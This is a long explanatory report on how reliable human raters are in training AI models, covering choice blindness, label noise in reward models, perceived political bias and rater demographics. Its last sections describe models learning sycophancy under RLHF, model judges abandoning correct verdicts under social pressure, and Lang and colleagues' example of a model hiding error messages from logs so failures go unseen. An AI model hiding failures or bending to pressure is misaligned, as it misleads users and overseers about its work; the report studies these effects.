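In a smaller set of 683 pairs, people gave conflicting scores on 136. The prompts were identical in 135 of those, but the answers were identical in only 65, and in 44 the answers also came from the same model. The 56.4% appears to come from a larger pool of about 44,000 pairs that the researchers matched in the same way.

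Some of the 44 true repeats show large changes in score. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. An accurate answer about whether people can bury a geocache received 89 and 15 from the same rater. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that in most of these cases people had no real preference.

The scores could also have depended on the other replies on the screen. A plain greeting might look excellent beside three worse replies and poor beside three better ones. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without visible numbers, and instructions that there were no right or wrong answers. The 44 cases also can't show how often raters were inconsistent, because the researchers selected them for having conflicting scores.

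PluriHarms gives a cleaner test because its raters judged how harmful prompts were, without seeing any answers. One of the researchers judged that three of the seven pairs of similar prompts made the same request in different words. Raters' two scores for these three pairs were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Large gaps were rare for harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) and most common for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems (24%). The other four pairs differed in substance, so some of the "conflicts" that contributed to the 36.7% were reasonable.

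### Showing raters the answer they rejected

Wu tested whether crowdworkers would notice if someone switched their choice. The method comes from Johansson and colleagues, who in 2005 asked people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps as they happened. This failure to notice is called choice blindness.

In Wu's version, 50 crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of short answers from HH-RLHF. After each of ten choices, a page showed only one answer, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify choosing it. On four of the ten pages, it was actually the answer they had rejected. In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the crowdworker wrote a justification without pointing out the mistake.

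One pair of answers addressed why Lucifer is called the morning star. A crowdworker chose the answer that explained a link with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the Moon and the Sun. The crowdworker praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Most justifications did not follow the swapped text so closely:

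| What the crowdworker wrote | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out that the answer was the wrong one | 18 | 9% |
| Described the answer they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the rejected answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Gave vague praise that could fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

More people described their original choice than the answer in front of them, so they had remembered something about their choice even though they didn't object to the swap. Others may have noticed and kept quiet. Twenty of the 50 crowdworkers showed some awareness of the swaps, nine of them only in a questionnaire at the end. Wu counted a swap as noticed only when someone explicitly wrote that the answer was not the one they had picked, so a complaint that the answer was poor didn't count. Some swaps may also have been hard to spot, because the two answers in a pair could differ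 in little more than a tenth of their text.

Wu treats the result as evidence that the labels used in RLHF are unstable. But the crowdworkers chose with both answers in view, and the computer recorded their choices before any swap. A person who can't remember or explain a choice may still have made a good one. Testing whether the labels were unstable would require asking people to repeat the comparisons, which the paper leaves to future work.

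The experiment is better evidence that people have limited knowledge of their own reasons. That matters for projects such as Nvidia's, which ask raters to explain each choice, because a fluent explanation is weak evidence of why the rater preferred an answer. In the Lucifer case, a rater cited accuracy to defend a false statement.

### Do model judges notice a switched choice?

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen model judges, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model picked an answer and explained why. In a follow-up message, Wu calmly told the model it had picked the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger. Nine of the models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%.

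The comparison with people is uneven because the models could still see both answers and their own explanation in the conversation. When the models had stated only their choice, without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, while six still caught nearly every false claim.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. In another condition, Wu described the model's choice correctly but argued that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider. Among the thirteen models with valid results, the median model switched to the other answer 91% of the time. A developer who collects verdicts automatically has no reason to argue with the judge, so this weakness matters mainly when a person discusses a verdict with the model. All fifteen models are well behind the best ones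 available in late 2026.

Without such pressure, models repeat their answers more consistently than people do. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Claude Opus 5.5 simulated survey participants twice and gave the same answer to about 96% of questions on social attitudes. The real participants gave the same answer 80% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later.

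But a repeatable verdict can still depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), model judges gave consistent verdicts on the same pairs about thirteen hours apart, yet between 16.5% and 36.3% of their judgements changed when the researchers reversed the order. Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal a bias towards whichever answer comes first.

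### What unstable labels do to a reward model

Models trained on a person's choices predict them less accurately when those choices are inconsistent. Keswani and colleagues trained small models on each person's kidney decisions, and the average error rate was up to 16 percentage points higher for people with the least stable choices than for those with the most stable.

Wu measured how corrupted labels affect reward models by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" answers in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Wu then trained two reward models on the altered data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), and tested them on pairs with their original labels.

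One measure was the reward signal, meaning the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. It halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa and about 33% for Gemma. The smaller model's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the chosen answer higher, fell much more slowly:

| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
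| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how the gap can shrink while accuracy holds up. If the better answer wins 90% of comparisons, its score should be 2.20 higher. After someone flips 20% of the labels at random, it wins

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

of them. The gap falls to ln(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05, which is less than half of the original. But the better answer still has the higher score, so a test that checks only which answer is ahead finds nothing wrong.

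A smaller gap may be harmless, because the reward model would still rank the answers in the same order if every gap shrank in the same proportion. The changed verdicts are more worrying. When 10% of the labels were flipped, accuracy fell by 0.9 points and 11% of verdicts changed, which implies that about 6% of the test pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. A developer who monitored only accuracy would see almost no difference. Retraining on clean labels could also change some verdicts, so the flipped labels may not explain all of these changes. The corrupted models also relied more on length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were wrong.

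We can't compare these thresholds directly with the estimate that one choice in five goes against a rater's usual preference. The flips were added to any mistakes already in HH-RLHF, which Wu estimates at 10–15% of labels. By the earlier arithmetic, 63% agreement would imply an error rate nearer 25%, if none of the disagreement reflected real differences in taste. Commercial reward models are also usually much larger and, if the difference between DeBERTa and Gemma is a guide, may tolerate more errors.

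### Why mistakes on close pairs do more harm

Wu also used score gaps to choose which 30% of the labels to flip. Flipping labels on the pairs with the largest gaps left the reward signal mostly intact, while flipping those on the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the smaller model's verdict changed on 40% of the test pairs, twice as many as when the same number of labels were flipped at random.

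This is partly because reward models learn most from pairs of answers they can't yet tell apart. In training, each pair changes the scores in proportion to one minus the probability that the model already gives to the recorded choice. That factor is 0.10 when the model gives the recorded choice a 90% probability, and 0.50 when it is undecided. The model therefore learns little from correct labels on easy pairs.

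This can't be the whole explanation, because a wrong label on an easy pair pushes even harder, at 0.90. Another likely reason is that the obvious differences in easy pairs also occur elsewhere in the data, where correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones. Finer distinctions may appear only in the close pairs, where random flipping leaves 70% of the labels correct and targeted flipping leaves none.

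Raters seem less consistent on close pairs, as the 59% and 74% repeat rates suggest. But a rater who can't decide and picks at random will still be right half the time, so indecision alone would do less damage than Wu's targeted flips. The experiment is more like a case where most raters make the same mistake, such as missing the wrong date in the Suez answer.

### Weighting raters by reliability

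Researchers can respond to unstable labels by giving more weight to the raters who seem most reliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this without reference labels. They assume that each comparison has an unobserved true preference and estimate how often each rater reports it correctly.

The method alternates between two steps until its estimates stabilize. First, it estimates the true preference in each pair from the raters' votes, giving more weight to raters whose current estimated reliability is higher. Then it compares each rater's votes with those estimates and updates the rater's estimated reliability. The method discards pairs that it classifies as ties, and in training it gives extra weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

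On the MultiPref dataset, this raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, because many narrow majorities no longer counted as a clear preference. Huang and colleagues then trained language models on the remaining labels without a separate reward model. With one common training method, Llama 3's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, while Qwen2.5's fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. The weighting did better in most of their other comparisons, but the benchmarks measure general answer quality, so they can't show whether the models made fewer factual errors.

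Like a majority vote, the method can't remove a mistake that most raters share, because it judges reliability by agreement with the other raters. Suppose the date matters in the Suez comparison and the method considers the four raters from the earlier example 80% reliable. Three chose Answer B, and only the fourth, who looked up the date, chose Answer A. If the two answers start out equally likely to be better, each vote changes the odds by a factor of 0.80 / 0.20, or 4. The odds in favour of Answer B are

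(4 × 4 × 4) / 4 = 16 to 1

The method rates Answer B as better and counts the fourth rater's vote as a mistake. If this happens often enough to lower that rater's estimated reliability to 50%, the vote no longer counts, and the odds for Answer B rise to 64 to 1. Since raters notice only about one factual error in five, the person who checks will often be outvoted in this way. Correcting the reliability estimate would take information other than the votes, such as a reference label.

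Removing inconsistent raters has a similar problem, because consistent raters can still be wrong. A rater who always picks the longer answer, for example, is perfectly consistent. Removing people can also change which opinions are represented. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that people whose ratings varied less within a theme, such as privacy, rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than people whose ratings varied more. In simulated panels of five, choosing raters only from the more consistent group changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. By this measure, someone who saw real differences between privacy questions would also count as inconsistent.

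## Can raters see bias in an answer, and do they agree on it?

Raters can often see bias when an answer uses loaded words or leaves out one side, but they can't see unequal treatment that appears only across hundreds of answers. They also disagree about what counts as bias, partly along lines of party, race and region. A false date is easier to judge, because a rater who doubts that the Suez Canal opened in 1867 can look it up, while no reference work can settle how much space each side of a tax dispute deserves.

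### Bias within a single answer

*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) defines bias in a text as wording, framing or presuppositions that systematically favour some people or groups. An answer about inheritance tax, for example, could call it a "death tax" (wording), discuss it only as a burden on family farms (framing), or explain why it failed without showing that it did (presupposition). Haak and Schaer add that whether readers notice such bias depends on their background and beliefs. Someone who has always said "death tax" may read the term as neutral.

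An answer can also be biased because of what it omits. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes an Alibaba model's answer to a question about the death penalty. The answer argued for abolition on the grounds that execution gives people no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers judged it left-leaning. The omission was probably easy to notice because most Americans know the arguments about the death penalty. On an unfamiliar topic, readers may miss an omission because they don't know there is another side.

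In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had people discuss a city budget with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, then used GPT-4 to classify what the models had written. The three versions did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques, such as repetition and appeals to authority, but they emphasized different considerations. For example, the conservative version focused on public safety and veterans, while the liberal one focused on equity and the vulnerable. A rater looking for pushy or manipulative language would therefore find little in either.

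Whether an answer includes both sides also depends on how much room it has. In 2026 the Washington Post tested chatbots on political questions with a limit of 30 words per answer, and reported that GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critic of that audit repeated it and removed its restrictions one after another:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left side only | Claude Opus 4.8, left side only |
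|---|---|---|
| As the Post reported | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No writing instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 16% | 0% |

The critic excluded a question as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. One excluded question asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Language models scored the answers, so the figures don't show what human raters would have noticed. But the figures suggest that raters would reach very different conclusions about the same model depending on which of its answers they saw.

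The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the chatbot Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones in the Post's audit, even though its makers built it on "conservative principles". Either Arya had picked up a slant from its training data or the test pushed models to the left. The replication makes it plausible that the test explains at least part of the result.

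Counting the sides an answer presents also misses some bias, because an answer can present both sides and still conclude in favour of one. When the critic had models score the answers more strictly, 73% of those from GPT-5.5 showed at least some preference for the left, although only 21% failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration.

### Bias that exists only across many answers

In an invented example, a model screens job applications and recommends 60% of applicants with one kind of name and 50% of equally qualified applicants with another. The bias is the difference between the two rates. Each rejection comes with a sensible reason, such as a gap in employment or a missing certificate, so no single answer looks wrong.

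The number of answers needed to detect that difference follows from a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.60 − 0.50)² ≈ 384

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 388, so an auditor needs about 390 answers per group, or 780 in all. Detecting a gap half as large, 5 points, would take roughly four times as many answers.

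A rater who saw ten applicants from each group would see, on average, six recommendations in one group and five in the other. But in about one case in four, the group that the model treats worse would get more recommendations, so even a rater who kept a careful tally could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

Pairwise comparison doesn't help, because both answers concern the same applicant. The rater picks the better-written assessment without seeing how the model treats applicants from the other group. An auditor can do better by designing an experiment that submits every application to the model twice, with only the name changed. If the name changes the verdict on 10% of applications, always in the same direction, about 80 applications are enough for the same chance of detection.

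The form of the question also affects how much bias a model's answers show. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested language models on questions about one person or group at a time, such as whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, and on questions that forced a choice, such as Mary or James. They scored the results on a scale where 0 means equal treatment and 1 means always favouring the same side. On three of their five tests of gender bias, models that considered one option at a time mostly scored within about 0.1 of zero. On one of those three tests, ten models scored between 0.51 and 0.82 when they had to choose between a stereotype and its opposite. Raters who see only questions about one person or group at a time may therefore miss a strong preference that appears when the model has to choose.

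### How people judge political slant

The largest study of this kind through 2025 is by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, and collected 180,126 judgements of the answers' slant. People judged nearly all the models left-leaning, and many Democrats agreed.

Harrison reports that this held for nearly all the models' answers on 18 of the 30 questions, among both Republicans and Democrats, though Republicans perceived a stronger slant. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the second strongest. Those from Google and DeepSeek were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

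With this many judgements, even a small average slant would be statistically significant, so "significantly left-leaning" doesn't mean strongly left-leaning. The averages also depend on who took part. A sample with more Republicans would have rated the same answers as more left-leaning on average.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round that included models released up to late summer 2025. People again judged all the major models except Gemini to be left-leaning, and they rated Grok, xAI's chatbot, as the furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. Republicans and Democrats each rated answers that leaned their own way more highly than the other party did, but both parties and independents gave their highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted.

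*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines an answer as leaning liberal if liberals approve of it more than conservatives do. In the study, 7,434 people gave 208,152 evaluations of 1,600 answers to prompts from Reddit users. By this measure, all the models leaned liberal by default except Grok, whose lean varied by issue.

One study found Grok to be the most left-leaning model, and the other found it to be the only model without a consistent liberal lean. xAI may have changed Grok between the studies, but the studies also took their questions from different sources, and approving of an answer is different from judging it neutral. A conservative might approve of a courteous, well-argued answer while recognising that it leans left.

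### Does perceived slant measure slant?

Hall argues that contested political questions have no ground truth, and that users' perceptions determine whether people trust an AI model on politics. On a question like the death penalty, people can agree on the facts and still weigh them differently, so the judgement of people from both parties may be the best reference label available. Many Democrats agreed with Republicans, which makes it less likely that Republicans were simply complaining about technology companies.

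However, *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) objects that survey participants' existing beliefs distort what they see as biased, and that some give insincere answers to send a partisan message. The objection is reasonable, but it explains the Republican judgements better than the Democratic ones.

More direct evidence comes from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants in a short message that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. After a conversation with ChatGPT, members of both parties who had seen this message were more likely to call it biased against them than those who had not, although ChatGPT's instructions were the same in every condition. The effect might be smaller for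 people who rate a written answer, because these participants were judging ChatGPT in general and the warning also changed how they argued with it.

Perceived neutrality can also conflict with accuracy. In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that both were bad and that people should decide for themselves. Hall cites this as an example of neutrality at all costs failing. Hall also told Harrison that what is factually correct may not always seem neutral. The Westwood study largely avoided this problem by using questions about values. It therefore offers little evidence of how raters would treat a plain statement of fact that one party dislikes, which is the harder case for anyone who wants accurate and unbiased answers.

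For now, perceived slant seems a fair measure of whether people with different political views would find an answer one-sided, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer should have been more balanced.

### Does noticing bias protect people from it?

Fisher and colleagues tested this with 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats. In one task, participants learned about two obscure political topics by talking to a model. In the other, they played a mayor who divided money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, and could revise the budget after discussing it with the model. Nobody told them that the model might be biased.

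People moved towards the model's position even when it opposed their own party's. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6.

Afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a biased version said it was probably or definitely biased, and the rate was the same in both parties. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would produce a rate close to this. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of people said the same of the neutral version, because anyone who assumes that all AI models are biased would count as having recognised the bias.

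People who recognised the bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't, but this is weak evidence that recognition makes no difference. Fisher and colleagues couldn't randomly assign people to notice bias, and they asked about it only after the conversations. People who had been persuaded may have been less willing to call the model biased, and those who had felt strong pressure may have been more willing. The study was also too small to rule out a modest protective effect.

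DiGiuseppe and Robison used warnings to make participants suspect bias, so they could randomise who was warned. Each participant held a belief that most economists reject, such as that rent control works as advertised or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds while staying truthful. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points among people who had read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strong warning therefore cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%).

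These results are compatible. Participants in the first experiment only vaguely sensed a slant, whereas the strong warning in the second named the opposing party and showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leaders. People who read this warning wrote longer and more argumentative messages, but the arguments they were resisting were accurate. A rater who expects political bias might also give a correct answer a lower rating, although neither experiment asked anyone to choose between two answers.

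### When statistics have already found the bias

Raters can't see a difference in rates between groups from single answers, but an auditor could find such differences by computer and ask people which ones matter. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for everyday decisions in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, gender identities or political views, with 20 characters in each group, and choose between two reasonable actions. In one scenario, the characters could take a preprinted name tag or make their own, and all 20 non-binary characters made their own.

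The researchers kept 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. They rewrote scenarios that showed no such difference, so the number doesn't measure how common such bias is. Because the groups were small, the study was also more likely to detect large gaps than small ones. A simple comparison of two groups of 20 would detect the difference between the 60% and 50% rates in the job example less than 10% of the time.

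For 306 of the scenarios, 500 Americans recruited through Prolific then saw two cases at a time and chose which deserved priority for a review of AI bias. They made 8,010 choices. When different people judged the same pair, they picked the same case 52.9% of the time, just above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement would be about the same if each pair split people 62 to 38.

A weak preference can still produce a ranking if enough people vote, and each case appeared in about 52 comparisons. Using the Bradley-Terry model, Alexander and colleagues found 70 cases whose priority was clearly above or below average, compared with an average of 17 when they shuffled the choices. People gave higher priority to decisions with high stakes and to cases in which every member of a group did the same thing. The size of the gap between groups correlated with priority only for political views, and that correlation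 was weak (0.26).

Participants' explanations suggest why. Many treated the simulated choices as claims about real people and asked whether they sounded true. In one scenario, female characters set off an outdoor siren more often than male ones when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem scared of anyone who rang the bell, while another wrote that "it definitely fits" how a woman would behave. When male characters called a child's caregiver more often than female ones did, a third participant, who believed women are more attentive to children, thought the numbers must be wrong.

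Raters can let a stereotype pass because they believe it, and can criticize an answer because it contradicts one. Of 451 explanations, 13, from eight people, endorsed a difference by appealing to a stereotype, and nine, from seven people, rejected a difference because it broke with a stereotype. Those shares are small, but participants already knew that every case involved a statistically significant difference, a hint that ordinary raters would not have.

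Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall, and the name tag case came 276th out of 306. Alexander and colleagues don't know why. Some participants found it believable that non-binary people would want more privacy, and a few rejected the category altogether. A low rank doesn't mean that participants thought a case was harmless, because they had to choose one case from each pair.

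### Who the raters are

Unlike most preference datasets, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has enough raters per item to show whether different groups judge the same item differently. In its main part, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and people who were trying to provoke it. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 judgements of each conversation.

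Raters saw one conversation at a time and answered 16 questions about its last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's label for the conversation was "unsafe". The combined label therefore mixes bias with other faults, though more than 20% of the conversations concerned race, and others concerned gender or politics. Raters spent a median of two minutes on each conversation.

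In-house safety experts at Google also labelled every conversation. Their verdict differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them, and the differences went mostly one way:

| | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Experts said unsafe, crowd majority said safe | 30% |
| Experts said safe, crowd majority said unsafe | 4% |

The researchers aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe conversations. If the experts considered about half of them unsafe, the crowd majority caught only about 40% of those (20 out of 50). However, the same experts write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels may partly reflect company policy. Some of the crowd's apparent misses could therefore be disagreements with that policy.

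Raters' backgrounds seem to have mattered in one example from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023). A user told the chatbot "let's look for the lynching tree", and it cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. Of the White raters, 36% called this unsafe, compared with 70% of the Black raters. The reply contains no slur or false statement, so a rater has to connect "lynching tree" with the murder of Black Americans to see what is wrong with it.

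The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and such large gaps are not typical. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the United States and India, Homan and colleagues found that neither race nor gender on its own clearly predicted how often people said "unsafe", but combinations of the two did. For example, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, while East Asian women were less likely. Some groups were small, with only ten Indigenous raters, so the estimates for particular groups are uncertain.

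Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used the same data to test whether members of a group agree with one another more than with everyone else. They divided chance-corrected agreement within a group by its agreement with outsiders, so a value above 1 suggests a shared point of view.

| Group in DICES | Agreement within the group | Agreement with other raters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
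| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

All of these figures are low, so people from the same group still disagreed a great deal. White women agreed with people outside their group more than with each other, and so did Asian women, so a single White or Asian woman on a panel can't represent the rest of her group. White men were fairly consistent mainly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe".

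### Culture and dialect

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same measure to a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged how offensive social media comments were. People wrote these comments, but the task is similar to spotting a stereotype in a model's answer. Agreement depended more on region than it had on race in DICES. North Americans agreed with one another about 1.3 times as much as with people elsewhere. The ratio was 1.4 for people in sub-Saharan Africa and 2.2 for people over 50 in the Chinese cultural region.

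The differences in rater background that affected agreement also varied by task. Age on its own had no significant effect on agreement in DICES but did in the international data. A developer therefore can't recruit from the same list of backgrounds for every kind of question. A company that hires all its raters in one country may see high agreement only because the panel didn't include people who would have objected.

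Dialect causes a related problem, because raters can mistake an unfamiliar way of speaking for rudeness. Aroyo and colleagues cite work by Halevy and colleagues showing that unfavourable labels for African American English carry over into programs that detect hate speech. Homan and colleagues summarise research by Sap and colleagues in which raters' demographics and attitudes were more closely related to whether they flagged anti-Black posts than to how they judged posts in African American English. Both studies concern social media posts, so they don't show whether a rater comparing two chatbot answers would penalise the one in a less familiar dialect.

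### What a majority vote does to a minority's warning

The lynching tree conversation shows how the make-up of a panel can decide a label. Suppose a developer collects three judgements and goes with the majority. If each rater independently calls the reply unsafe 36% of the time, as the White raters did, the final label is "unsafe" in

3 × 0.36² × 0.64 + 0.36³ = 0.30

or 30% of cases. With three raters who each do so 70% of the time, as the Black raters did, it is "unsafe" in 78% of cases. The conversation is the same, but the recorded verdict usually changes.

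Adding raters and taking a majority vote can make them more likely to miss bias that only a minority recognises. In a hypothetical case, 20% of raters recognise a coded insult 70% of the time, and the other 80% recognise it 10% of the time. A rater chosen at random catches it 22% of the time (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1). A majority vote catches it 12% of the time with three raters, 7% with five, and 2% with eleven.

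The people who recognise the insult would seem unreliable, like the rater who looked up the Suez date. Homan and colleagues looked for unreliable raters partly by checking who disagreed with others unusually often, though they examined each person's answers before removing anyone. In DICES, the quality checks removed between 17% and 21% of the raters in every racial group except the Latine one, which lost nobody and later had the highest agreement of any group. That may be a coincidence, since there were only 22 Latine raters, but it shows why a developer should look at who a filter removes.

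### Noise to remove or information to keep?

Many developers treat disagreement between raters as noise. Training usually needs one label per pair, and some raters are careless. The DICES team found raters who answered suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same rating. Vague instructions also create disagreement unrelated to raters' backgrounds. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote their instructions, agreement among themselves more than doubled. And a rater who chooses differently when shown the same pair again can hardly be said to hold a minority view. If disagreement is noise, the sensible response is to write clearer guidelines, drop unreliable raters and combine the remaining ratings.

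Aroyo and colleagues take the opposite position, arguing that a dataset should record the variety of a population's views on safety. They avoid calling differences between raters "bias". A single label doesn't show whether 51% or 95% of people chose it, or whether those who disagreed had anything in common. If most of the people a stereotype describes object to it and few others do, averaging everyone's answers removes the most useful part of the data.

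In the same dataset, some disagreement can come from carelessness and some from differences in raters' knowledge or values. To test whether a pattern of agreement is stronger than chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle raters' demographic details and recalculate the agreement many times. This rules out some noise, but they acknowledge that it doesn't separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement caused by, for example, poor training in one pool of raters.

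The case for keeping disagreement is stronger for questions of bias than for factual errors. Three raters who accept a false date are wrong, and a fourth who looked it up can prove it. Often no such proof exists for the siren or the death penalty, and the split between raters may be the most accurate record a developer can keep. The lynching tree falls between the two, because a rater who explained the phrase might change the others' minds. A developer who stores only the majority's verdict can't find out later which kind of disagreement it was.

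## Does training on raters' choices teach models to exploit their mistakes?

Training on raters' choices can leave a model with errors that are unusually hard to spot, and it can make some errors more common. The theory behind both effects is sound, but the best-known experiment had serious flaws. The clearest real-world case, a ChatGPT update in 2025, involved ratings from ordinary users rather than paid raters.

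### Fewer errors, but harder to find

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 100 contain an obvious error, another 100 contain a subtle one, and the rest are correct. Raters catch 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, and the developer removes every answer they flag. For the last row of the table, we assume that new raters then check the remaining answers and catch the same percentages of each type of error.

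| | Obvious errors left | Subtle errors left | Subtle errors as a share of all errors | Share of errors that raters would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| After one round | 20 | 80 | 80% | 32% |
| After two rounds | 4 | 64 | 94% | 24% |

The first round improves the data by cutting the share of answers with an error from 20% to 11%. But false acceptance rises from 50% to 68%, even though the raters are as good as before and nobody has tried to mislead them. A model trained on the remaining answers will tend to make the kinds of error that raters miss.

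The developer will also overestimate the improvement. Raters flagged 10% of the original answers and would flag only 3.6% of those left after one round, a drop of almost two-thirds, but errors have actually fallen by less than half.

### When training makes an error more common

RLHF also pushes a model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this with a standard formula. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × r), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A flaw becomes more common if answers that have it receive a larger multiplier, on average, than answers that don't.

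In the earlier calculations with a 20% detection rate, the correct answer won 60% of comparisons when style played no part and 44% when the wrong answer had a more attractive style. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time before training, and the reward model learns these win rates exactly:

| Strength of training (β) | Wrong answers, equal style | Wrong answers, more attractive style |
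|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 5% | 40% |
| 8 | 1% | 63% |

When the correct and incorrect answers match in style, training almost eliminates the error even though 80% of raters miss it. Missed errors become dangerous when raters share a preference for the wrong answer's style that makes it score higher than the correct one. Random mistakes in the labels don't reverse the scores in this way.

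Real training differs from the formula because a reward model also generalises from other pairs and developers stop well short of the formula's ideal result. However, in Shapira and colleagues' experiments with several models and datasets, the direction of the reward gap predicted whether the flaw became more or less common. Training also has little to amplify if the model almost never made the error beforehand.

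### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters can't see some errors however carefully they read. For example, when a model searches the web or runs commands on a computer, a rater may see only a log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how training on raters' choices affects a model in that situation.

In one example, a model has to install software, and the rater reads a log of its work. A failed installation normally produces an error message, but the model can add an instruction that hides the message. The log then contains nothing about the installation, so the rater can't tell whether the model tried and failed or never tried.

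Some invented scores show what happens next. Suppose the rater gives 0 to a skipped installation, −1 to a failure with a visible error message, and −5 to a hidden failure, because the user will discover it later. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, the silent log is worth

0.10 × (−5) + 0.90 × 0 = −0.5

That is higher than the −1 for an honest error message, so training rewards the model for hiding errors. With these scores, the rater would have to suspect a hidden failure more than 20% of the time for showing errors to score higher. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, the model switched from hiding errors to showing them at the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

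Raters who are too suspicious cause a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log. A rater who assumes the model skipped the installation will score good work too low, and the model learns to print long logs that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the first problem deceptive inflation. "Deceptive" refers to the rater's false impression, whether or not the model intends it.

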